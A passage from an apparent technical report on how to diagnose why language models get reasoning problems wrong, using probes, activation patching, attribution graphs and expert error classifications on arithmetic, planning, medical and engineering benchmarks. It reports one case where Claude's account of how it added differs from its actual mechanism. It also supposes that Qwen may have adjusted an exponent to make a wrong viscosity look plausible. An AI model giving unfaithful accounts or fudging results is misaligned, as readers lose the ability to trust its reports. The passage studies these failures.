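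The models were mostly comparing the digits in the two lines. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that respond when the digits match, and patching six of them controlled whether Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged the error. These heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could recover the correct sum only in the higher layers, so the check took place before the model had finished the sum. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points, with little loss on the other errors.

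This looks like a selection error. Comparing two numbers is a valid way to catch a copying mistake, but it can't catch a wrong sum that appears twice. The model could do the sum, but its check didn't use the result. The evidence covers only additions of two single-digit numbers. The intervention also made the result available to the check, so it doesn't show that the model would recalculate on its own. It does suggest a remedy that takes little extra computation. If a model writes out the sum again before judging it, the result is in its text, where all its layers can use it.

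### A correct value that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also fail to report a value it has. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* with a simple lookup. A prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds some filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler, and asks for KEY1. The answer is one of about 50 words. A model can fail by giving the wrong one of these words or by giving none of them. The second failure suggests that it didn't recognise what kind of answer was needed.

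With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20 percent of the time. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations from trials where the model gave a wrong word from the list. The probe recovered the right word in 74 percent of those trials, compared with about 2 percent by chance. They conclude that the model had encoded the answer but failed to use it.

They express the difference through mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

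available information = what the internal state reveals about the right value
used information = what the model's chosen answer reveals about the right value
routing efficiency = used information ÷ available information

Picking out one of 50 equally likely words takes about 5.6 bits. If the internal state fully determines the right word but the model answers at random, all 5.6 bits are available, the model uses none of them, and the efficiency is zero.

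Researchers can't observe these quantities directly, but they can use Fano's inequality to calculate a minimum amount of information from an accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word above the other candidates in 25.5 percent of trials, so it used at least 0.64 bits. The probe's 74 percent accuracy corresponds to a minimum of about 3.35 bits. Karim and colleagues treat the second figure as only a rough guide because it comes from failed trials alone. Even if it were reliable, dividing one minimum by the other wouldn't give the efficiency. Efficiency also doesn't depend on whether answers are right. A model that always said "banana" for "apple", and swapped all the other words just as regularly, would have an efficiency of 1 and never answer correctly.

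When the filler before the question was 1,024 tokens long, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised success from 0 of 400 to 399 of 400. This shows that the model can copy a value from nearby text, so the distance was the obstacle. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the value but wasn't using it, because the restatement supplied it again. The probe's accuracy had fallen to 39 percent at 512 tokens, so by 1,024 much of the information may have been missing from the final state. Karim and colleagues also designed controls that restate a wrong value or add an uninformative line, but they report results only for the true value.

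Restating the value didn't always help. On a version that asked for the first of several values given to the same key, Llama-3.2-3B improved only from 0 to 0.3 percent at 2,048 tokens. It had stopped answering with words from the list, and a nearby copy of the value didn't fix that.

### Sorting failures by what a probe can read

If a probe can reveal information a model doesn't use, it might also show whether a model that fails lacks the answer or just doesn't express it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on planning problems in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. The problems included deciding what an action would change and whether a situation can ever arise. They trained a probe to predict from a Qwen3.5 model's activations whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared it with the model's own verdict. The probe was right 66 percent of the time and the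 model 50 percent.

| Probe | Model's verdict | Their label | Share of cases | Expected if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Successful | 34% | 33% |
| Right | Wrong | Externalization failure | 32% | 33% |
| Wrong | Right | Spurious | 16% | 17% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Latent absent | 18% | 17% |

The paper gives the second and fourth shares, and the other two follow from the overall accuracies. It concludes that failures to express available information are the largest class of error. But the last column shows that a probe with 66 percent accuracy would produce nearly the same table if its results were independent of the model's verdicts. On a balanced yes-or-no question, a probe that detected the answer in 32 percent of cases and gave a random result in the rest would also score 66 percent. About half of its correct predictions would be due to chance, so a tester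 can't assume that the model had the answer in any particular case in the second row.

The differences between tasks are more informative. The probe reached 88 percent on predicting what an action changes, and 45 percent of cases there were externalization failures, too many for lucky guesses to explain most of them. It scored 71 and about 58 percent on two of the tasks that involve judging which situations and actions can ever become possible. The planning team thinks the models may largely lack the ability those tasks need. A separate test on Qwen3.5-27B fits this view for one of the two tasks. Accuracy rose from 57 to 70 percent when the prompt supplied a complete list of reachable states, but fell to 35 percent when the model had to write a program to produce the list.

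### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same kind of failure in an agent, a model that acts repeatedly in an environment. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to cross a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated what the model's activations revealed about its position, the key and the door. A second program inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each state. From these the researchers calculated

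belief-action gap = value of the best action, given the decoded belief − value of the action taken

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, but the decoded beliefs became less precise. On combinations of position, key and door that the probe hadn't seen in training, it identified the right cell 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions fit the available information better without giving the model a more precise picture of the environment.

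The gap is only as reliable as the estimate of what the model values. On new states, that estimate predicted 29 percent of the four-way choices made before reasoning, barely above chance, and 45 percent of those made after it. A better fit alone could shrink the gap. More direct evidence comes from three cases where the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

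The study also tested what controls the choice. Inserting a sentence that recommended the model's second-ranked action always changed its current preference when its confidence was below 70 percent, and did so in 62.5 percent of cases when its confidence was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the preference in under 10 percent of cases. Editing the model's activations had far less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a chosen action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. This is less surprising given that the probe at that site had read how settled the choice was, not which action the model would take. Okcu and colleagues note that the information might still play a role that their edits didn't reach.

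### How models add

Addition is the best case for finding an actual procedure, since researchers know the right answer and can test thousands of sums. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. As Queloz and Beckmann describe it, one path estimated that the sum was about 92, while another worked out from the last digits that it ended in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

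The explanation was therefore unfaithful, but both procedures are sound. An estimate that is off by less than 5, combined with the correct last digit, always determines the sum. The mismatch matters when the answer is wrong. Suppose the estimate had been 88. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. Someone who trusted Claude's explanation would blame a forgotten carry, when the actual error was in the estimate.

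Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether a model uses the same machinery for different kinds of addition. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and later converted 14 to February. It did not count around a circle of 12, even though it represents the months in a circle. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's block, do the addition for months and for other cyclic concepts.

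Separate groups of these neurons track the sum in cycles of different lengths, including 2, 5 and 10. In a cycle of 5, the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 all share the same position, because each leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a cycle of 20 distinguishes them. This finding comes much closer to identifying a general procedure than a probe result does, because it identifies an intermediate value that nobody would expect from the question, and the same parts of the model produce that value across tasks.

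Researchers disagree about how unified such machinery is. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic in Llama-3-8B to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain remainder. The two accounts overlap, since both include neurons that track remainders. A collection of narrow rules can also form a sound method if it covers the whole class of problems.

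Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons when arithmetic appears as symbols, as Python code or in a word problem. They found a set of neurons shared across the formats. They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction.

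Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. If so, a model that fails a word problem may still contain the method for the sum. But the neurons whose activations the researchers copied are in the later layers, where the model is already forming the answer, so the copied activations may simply have supplied the answer. The researchers compared the transfer with activations from a different sum and with randomly chosen neurons. Those controls can show that the effect is specific to the sum and to the neurons, but not whether the failed run went wrong in the adding or earlier, by misreading the numbers in the story.

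### A sound procedure alongside shortcuts

Queloz and Beckmann generalise from cases like these, arguing that a language model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality, which can support, replace or override one another. A sound procedure might stay inactive on a particular problem, receive a garbled version of it, or be overridden by a stronger but less reliable mechanism. In each case, the model gives a wrong answer even though it contains a sound procedure for the problem.

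Their most detailed example is a small model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Its routes sometimes implied impossible streets, and it did badly when the researchers forced detours. Vafa's team concluded that the model was far from recovering the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later extracted an accurate map from its activations. They traced the errors to the part of the model that locates the taxi on that map, which produced too weak a signal on long trips and detours.

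In a second example, Daking Rai and colleagues found in 2025 that models failed to balance brackets when unreliable mechanisms overpowered reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent. That is a selection error inside the network, and it is hard to see how amplifying existing mechanisms could have taught the model to balance brackets.

Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that a model lacks a method because a known circuit is inactive, since another circuit may perform the same function. They also warn against drawing that conclusion from the presence of a crude heuristic, which may be one part of a sound procedure, as Claude's estimate of 92 was.

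Both warnings are fair, but they make it very hard to show that a method is missing. A large network has enormously many possible subcircuits, and someone who searches long enough may find one that performs well on the test problems by chance or by design. The working criterion's rule about obstacles therefore applies here too. The tester should specify the intervention in advance, without using the right answers to choose it, and then try it on new problems. By that standard, a circuit that already operates across several tasks, such as Llama's 28 neurons, is better evidence of a method than one that works only after a researcher isolates it.

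### Error signatures in attribution graphs

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tried to automate part of the diagnosis in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026). Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (first released in 2025), builds an attribution graph for each written step of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning and summarises the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how strongly they influence the output. A classifier learns from these numbers to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

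They score the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows the results of training the classifier on one kind of problem and testing it on another.

| Trained on | Tested on true-or-false logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K word problems |
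|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best rival method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The signatures work on the kinds of problem the classifier was trained on but transfer poorly to others. A classifier trained on logic did worse than chance on word problems. Training on all three kinds of problem largely solved this, but it requires labelled mistakes from each, so the method can't yet recognise faulty reasoning in general. Even with a score of 92.5, there are many false alarms. To catch 95 percent of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier would also flag 37 percent of the correct ones. On word problems, it would flag 80 percent of the correct steps. It also learns only whether a step is wrong, not whether the model lacked a sound method or misapplied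 one.

The interventions are more relevant to that question. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and ended with 105. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer of 147. They corrected a second error by amplifying a feature that was too weak.

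The model had already written that it would follow the order of operations, so the first case looks like a sound method in which the multiplication was done too early. The repair doesn't confirm this, because once multiplication was blocked, adding the remaining 7 was the obvious next step, and a model with no method for handling brackets might have done the same. A better test would apply the same change to many expressions, including some where multiplication should come first. Zhao and colleagues describe the repair as a proof of concept and "not a general-purpose solution".

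### Near-perfect decoding and few repairs

The results for repair were much less encouraging in a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability*. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a hazard that needed action. Qwen2.5-7B's replies flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1 percent), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

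The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the models' activations. Steerling-8B, the second model, routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, which made it easy to adjust. In Qwen, they adjusted features associated with hazards and also pushed the activations towards those from cases where Qwen had flagged a hazard.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
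|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set hazard-related features to the level seen in successful cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patch layer 22 towards successful cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer layer 23 towards successful cases | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two rows show the strongest setting tried. At a tenth of that strength, steering layer 23 corrected five cases and made five correct ones wrong, which was no better than a random change. The best result left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected.

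The size of the original gap is doubtful. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while 45.1 percent is the share of hazards the replies flagged, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The program that scored the replies also searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When a more flexible program scored the replies, Qwen's share rose to 72.9 percent. About half of the 79 "missed" hazards were therefore scoring mistakes, and some of the "corrections" may have been only changes of wording.

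The probe's score may not reflect medical knowledge either. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that could only detect whether a message was written for the study would have an AUROC of about 83 percent. The actual probe scored 96 percent at the earliest layer tested, before the model had done much processing, so vocabulary and style could account for most of its success. The study is stronger evidence that these edits don't reliably repair a model than that the model recognised the hazards it missed.

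### Is the probe doing the work?

The triage result illustrates the main objection to probes. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a pattern that the model never uses, or compute the answer itself from simpler information. If the activations contain 240 and 5, a flexible probe could learn to divide them. Even a linear probe can learn to add 5 and 8 to get 13 if the model stores them as quantities, and its success would show only that the model had encoded the numbers in the question.

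Several controls reduce this risk. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as easily, its success on the real labels is better evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the model represents. A tester can also check whether a probe works on earlier layers. *The Validation Gap* does well on this test because the correct sum became readable only in the higher layers, but the triage probe does badly.

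Karim and colleagues' probe scored about 2 percent on the input to the first layer, but this is a weak control because they read the activations at the last token. That token is the same opening bracket in every prompt, so its input to the first layer gave the probe nothing to read. Their use of a linear probe on the last layer is more reassuring, because the model chooses its next word by a nearly linear calculation on the same activations. The probe therefore had little more computing power than the model's final step.

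A tester could also check the probe on new problems. For the car problem, they could train a probe for total time on two-leg trips and test it on five-leg trips. They could also compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the distances and speeds in the question. If the classifier does as well, the probe gives no reason to think the model had computed the total.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To show that, the tester has to predict a specific result of changing the information inside the model, such as an answer of 30 km/h when the total time becomes 8 hours, then make the change and compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size. If the predicted result doesn't appear, the model may still be using a copy of the information stored elsewhere. If a probe finds nothing, the information may be in a form that the probe can't read. Internal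 evidence can therefore make a strong case that a model has a method and misapplied it, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the method is missing.

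## A full diagnosis worked through on engineering problems

Most studies apply one test to one set of models, so their results are hard to combine into a diagnosis. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applied several tests to the same models. The October 2026 version of the benchmark has 150 templates, 30 each from chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that draws realistic values, writes a question and calculates the answer. It also records the quantities a solver would normally find along the way, which the paper calls milestones. Eleven models each answered 2,250 questions, 15 from each template.

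### From question to scored steps

In one template, the solver must find the volume of a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction takes place. In an example with invented numbers, 10 litres of liquid flow in each minute, carrying 3 moles of substance A per litre. The rate constant is 0.25 per minute, and 80 percent of A has to react.

sproclib's *Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor (CSTR)*, a page of software documentation, gives the balance for A when the reaction rate is proportional to its concentration. If the tank runs steadily, the concentration inside doesn't change, and the balance can be solved for the volume:

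volume = flow × (inlet concentration − outlet concentration) ÷ (rate constant × outlet concentration)

The outlet concentration appears in the rate because a well-mixed tank has the same composition as the liquid leaving it, as *CSTR Analysis* explains. The solution has four milestones:

1. The outlet concentration is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 moles per litre.
2. The reaction rate is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 moles per litre per minute.
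3. The tank must convert 10 × (3 − 0.6) = 24 moles per minute.
4. The volume is 24 ÷ 0.15 = 160 litres.

The evaluator first compares the final answer with the known answer. It then searches the whole response for each milestone, accepting values within 0.5 percent and allowing for a change of units. If it can't find a milestone, another language model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, classifies it as reached in another form, unnecessary or missed. A separate program recalculates the arithmetic, and MiMo checks the remaining steps for errors.

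Suppose one model works out 24 ÷ 0.15 as 140. This is an execution slip, and the model still gets credit for three of the four milestones. Another model uses the inlet concentration in the rate, gets 0.75 and answers 32 litres. It still reaches 24 and perhaps 0.6, although its formula is wrong for this tank. A third model might calculate 10 × 0.8 ÷ (0.25 × 0.2) = 160 directly. That is correct, but it gets credit for only one milestone because the score is based on the steps in the reference solution.

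Real answers can be harder to diagnose. One question gave a formula for the viscosity of a gas, with the molar mass in grams per mole and the molecule's diameter in angstroms. The correct result was 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, but the open model Qwen3-235B-2507 answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The arithmetic program flagged Qwen's last division, of 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹. The correct quotient is about 6.763 × 10¹³.

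Correcting the division would make the answer far worse. The two numbers show that Qwen had converted the mass to kilograms and the diameter to metres, but the constant in the formula works only with the original units. The conversion was therefore the first fault, and Qwen may then have changed the exponent to get a plausible viscosity. The evaluator credited three of the seven milestones, but all three were converted values, so a reader who took that credit as proof of a sound start would have missed the conversion error.

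### What wrong answers retained

Even so, milestones show whether a wrong answer had anything to do with the right solution. Some numbers will match by chance, so Gull and colleagues also compared each wrong answer with the milestones of another version of the same question, which gives the chance level in the table. Scores run from 0 to 1, with half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Score | Wrong answers examined | Milestones stated | Chance level | Answers that reached every milestone |
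|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 20 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 61 | 64.0% | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.942 | 116 | 54.8% | 9.9% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.917 | 174 | 51.5% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 173 | 58.6% | 17.5% | 24.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 335 | 45.5% | 11.7% | 14.6% |

The last four rows show the lowest-scoring models. Their wrong answers contained about half of the expected quantities, several times more than chance would produce. These models were usually working on the right problem and got part of the way to the solution.

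When an answer reaches every milestone but is still marked wrong, the cause is often how answers are checked rather than a reporting error. The milestone check accepts values within 0.5 percent, while the answer check is stricter and, for 17 templates, also requires a set number of digits. Across all eleven models, 108 answers on those templates were within 0.2 percent of the target but counted as wrong, though an engineer might accept many of them.

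### What the experts found

Gull and colleagues drew 137 wrong answers from four models and had three experts in the relevant branch of engineering classify the error in each, without knowing which model wrote it. The experts went through six kinds of error, from the most fundamental to the least, and stopped at the first that applied. An answer with both a wrong formula and an arithmetic error is therefore labelled a formula error. The table gives the majority label for each answer and the closest term in this report.

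| Experts' label | Closest term | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value, constant or equation | Missing method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong setup or assumption | Selection error | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong formula or principle | Missing method or selection error | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong sign or direction | Usually execution slip | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
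| Wrong calculation | Execution slip | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| No error | – | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 |

The sixth kind, unit errors, was never the majority label. Calculation errors accounted for 87 of the 130 answers in which the experts found a fault. Their share fell as the problems got harder, from 88 percent of the experts' readings on easy templates to 57 percent on advanced ones, while wrong formulas and principles rose from 3 to 28 percent.

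The experts agreed unusually well. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.91 overall and lowest for gpt-oss-20b, at 0.84. Engineering problems with one right answer are probably easier to classify than the tutoring transcripts that Cohn and colleagues used. The fixed order of questions also helped because the experts didn't have to decide which of two errors mattered more.

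An early version of the benchmark, called EngChain, gave the opposite result. GPT-4o classified the steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions that didn't match the reference. It judged 1,072 of them to be real errors, and classed 59 percent of those as conceptual and only 14 percent as calculation errors. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the models and problems were different and GPT-4o was judging single steps in both right and wrong answers. But Cohn and colleagues found that model judges favour conceptual explanations, so the human readings are the better guide here.

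### Equations, a calculator and time to reason

If a model fails because it can't recall an equation, supplying the equation should help. For 135 templates, Gull and colleagues added the governing equations to the question, but no data tables. In other experiments they offered a Python interpreter or turned on reasoning before the answer. The starting scores vary slightly because the experiments used different sets of questions.

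| Change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations supplied | 0.980 → 0.989 | 0.853 → 0.837 | 0.810 → 0.878 |
| Python interpreter offered | 0.982 → 0.992 | 0.862 → 0.859 | Not tested |
| Reasoning turned on | Already on | 0.852 → 0.969 | Already on |

The equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 0.068. Some of that gain came from the model running out of room less often and so returning fewer empty responses. On the 388 questions it answered both times, the gain was 0.044. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini stayed within 0.05 of their earlier scores, the margin Gull and colleagues had set for a negligible change. The experiment had no control with an equally long but irrelevant passage, so the longer prompt might explain some of gpt-oss-20b's gain. Some questions, such as the viscosity question, already gave the formula, so the extra equations could add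 little.

Offering GPT-5.4 mini an interpreter did not improve its score, even though three quarters of its real errors were calculation errors. This is probably because using the interpreter was optional, and GPT-5.4 mini used it on only 18 percent of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 used it on 66 percent but had almost no room to improve. The experiment measures the value of offering a tool, so a tester who wants to isolate the effect of arithmetic would have to require its use.

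Reasoning made by far the largest difference. It recovered about four fifths of the marks GPT-5.4 mini had lost, without supplying any engineering knowledge. It raised Gemma 4 26B's score by 0.070 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 0.038. The larger GPT-5.4, which Gull and colleagues ran on 450 questions as a reference point, rose from 0.951 to 0.997, so strong models have nearly solved the benchmark.

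### Diagnosing three models

GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning mostly uses suitable methods but carries them out badly. The evidence for this is strong. Experts attributed 29 of its 38 real errors to calculation, and providing equations didn't help, but turning on reasoning did. Seven of the 38 were errors of setup or formula, so the cause of any single wrong answer still needs checking. The diagnosis applies only to the model without reasoning, because the experts didn't read any of the answers it gave with reasoning on. Its failures with reasoning on are fewer and may have a different mix of causes.

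**Claude Sonnet 5** probably fails for similar reasons, though this is less certain. Its wrong answers contained 85 percent of the milestones, and calculation accounted for 12 of its 17 real errors. With so few errors, the true share due to calculation could be anywhere from about 47 to 87 percent. The experiments can't narrow this range because a model that starts at 0.98 has little to gain from any kind of help. Claude Sonnet 5 has working methods for nearly all of these templates, but the evidence is too limited to establish why it fails on the rest.

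Half of **gpt-oss-20b**'s 36 real errors were in calculation, and half were of the three more fundamental kinds. It was the only model to invent constants or equations. Supplying the equations recovered about a third of its lost marks, or less excluding empty responses. Both results suggest that it often doesn't produce the right equation unaided.

That need not mean it lacks the method altogether. On 58 templates, all 15 versions follow the same derivation, and no model failed every version on more than four of these templates. gpt-oss-20b was one of the two models that most often solved some versions of a template and failed others. A model with no method for a template should fail nearly all of its versions, since the answers are hard to guess. The successes probably don't come from memorised wording, because rewording 275 of the questions did not reliably change any model's score. The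 evidence fits better with a model that has learned the equations but recalls them unreliably and makes frequent slips.

There is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b has both kinds of fault, but the averages are little help in explaining a particular wrong answer. Supplying the equations can't show whether the model failed to recall a method or never had it, and neither can the experts' category for a wrong formula. The fault on a single template is best diagnosed from the model's unaided attempts at it.

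### Misstated rules behind correct answers

The diagnosis so far starts from wrong answers. A solution with a correct answer can also contain a false rule, and the evaluator misses nearly all of these. Gull and colleagues took 120 clean solutions and planted one defect in each. In 60 they changed a digit in an intermediate value, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule, formula or criterion but left every number unchanged.

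One solution needed the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the area of the flowing water divided by the length of channel wall and bed that it touches. The original step read R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The altered step read R = P / A, followed by the same numbers. The arithmetic and final answer are still correct, and the milestones still match.

The deterministic checks, which compare numbers and redo calculations, caught none of the 60 misstated rules, which had correct numbers beside them. Gull and colleagues also showed single steps to four model judges and counted a defect as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and passed the original. Grok 4.6 flagged 22 of the 60 misstated rules, GPT-5 flagged 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 8. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the evaluator's own judge, caught 16 of the 51 for which it returned a verdict. The four judges caught 43 to 52 of the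 60 changed digits, and none flagged an original step.

Such defects may be rare in practice. In a separate set of 300 responses, experts found 178 incorrect steps behind correct answers, and 175 were calculation slips. Those responses came from five models on 15 templates, so misstated rules could be more common elsewhere. A human reader can catch some misstated rules by checking the units. P / A divides metres by square metres, so it can't give a radius in metres.

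## What each diagnosis means for trusting an analysis

An engineer with a model's analysis has to decide whether to use it, repair it or throw it away. The diagnosis matters because a repair for one kind of fault usually leaves the others in place. Someone who suspects a slip in the car problem and recomputes (60 + 40) ÷ 2 will get 50 again, and may feel reassured even though the right answer is 48.

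| Diagnosis | Remedy | What the reader can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Missing method | Take the method from a handbook, a specialist or tested software, and redo the analysis | The inputs, if they are right |
| Selection error | List the method's conditions, find the one that fails, and switch to a method that suits the problem | Anything that doesn't depend on the unsuitable method |
| Execution slip | Recompute the faulty step and every step that depends on it, preferably with a program | The method and all the other steps |
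| Reporting error | Ignore the stated answer and derive it again from the steps | All the steps |

Using an outside method corrects both selection errors and missing methods, so it is the safer choice when the reader can't tell which occurred. However, it takes more work than checking conditions.

The diagnosis also affects what to ask the model next. After a slip, its other analyses of the same kind are probably usable once a program has redone the arithmetic. After a selection error, giving it standard problems is a reasonable risk, but its answers to unusual ones need more careful checking. If the model lacks the method, the reader should supply it before using the model for that class of problem.

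### What a vote can repair

A common safeguard is to run the analysis several times and take the majority answer. Suppose that each run is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three runs are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

| Each run is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right |
|---|---|---|
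| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 0% (stable error) | 0% | 0% |

Voting reduces variance but not bias. More votes don't remove a stable error, and if a model is usually wrong on a question, the majority answer is wrong even more often.

A reader can't tell which row applies from a benchmark accuracy of 70 percent. If the model always solves the same 70 percent of the questions and never solves the rest, voting leaves the score at 70 percent.

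The pattern of disagreement is useful too. If a model is right on 70 percent of runs and its slips produce different wrong numbers, at least two of three runs will agree on the right answer 78.4 percent of the time. In the other 21.6 percent, no two will agree, so the reader can tell that something is wrong. If the slips always produce the same wrong number, at least two runs will agree on it in that 21.6 percent of cases, which can make it look reliable.

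### Two remedies for medical calculations

A study of medical calculations shows how specific a remedy can be. Take a formula that doctors use to estimate how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

For an invented patient, a 60-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, the result is 68 mL per minute. A model that leaves out the 0.85 gets 80. One that copies last week's creatinine of 0.8 from her notes gets 85. A third might use the right formula and values but multiply wrongly.

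In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) graded these stages separately. They started from MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient descriptions with questions based on 55 widely used medical calculators, and kept 940 cases after removing 108 faulty ones. The original benchmark accepts a final answer within 5 percent of the right one, so it would pass an answer of 70 for the patient above. Wang and colleagues required the right formula, the right values from the notes, correct arithmetic and a correct final answer. Under these rules, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent. Part of the drop may come from the narrower tolerance for rounding rather than from faulty reasoning that the old score had hidden.

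They then built a system with two remedies. It looks up the relevant formula and adds it to the prompt, and it has the model write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. The table shows how many errors of four kinds Llama-3.1-8B made with each remedy. One answer can contain several errors.

| Help given | Wrong formula | Wrong arithmetic | Wrong value taken from the notes | Clinical meaning misjudged |
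|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 757 | 426 | 301 | 305 |
| Formula only | 211 | 318 | 213 | 238 |
| Program only | 776 | 91 | 416 | 318 |
| Both | 170 | 74 | 237 | 223 |

Each remedy mostly repaired the fault it was meant for. The program cut arithmetic errors by more than three quarters but did not correct wrong formulas, so it calculated the wrong equation accurately. With both remedies, formula errors fell by 77.5 percent and arithmetic errors by 82.6 percent, but errors in taking values from the notes fell by only 21.3 percent. Neither remedy compares the inputs with the patient's record, so someone still has to do that.

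In a separate comparison, the full system scored 64.7 percent, compared with 25.6 percent without the formula lookup and 53.1 percent without the program. The lookup mattered more here, but a model that already recalls the formulas would gain less from it. On questions that ask for a score under clinical rules, such as one for the severity of a condition, GPT-4o did better with one worked example (62 percent) than with the full system (51 percent). A worked example also shows how to turn a patient's notes into a score, which a formula doesn't show.

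An easier and popular remedy is to ask the model to criticise and revise its own answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than two points. With self-review, Llama's arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 101, but its formula errors rose from 757 to 818. We would expect this pattern if rechecking lets a model catch its own slips but doesn't supply a formula it lacks.

A language model assigned most of these grades. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts about the formula 90 percent of the time and about the extracted values 78 percent, so the extraction figures are the least certain. The remedies also depend on a library of correct formulas. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the library from 55 to 785 formulas, the right one was still always among the top two results, which suggests that finding a formula is not the hard part with a good library.

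### A sound plan can still lead to a wrong result

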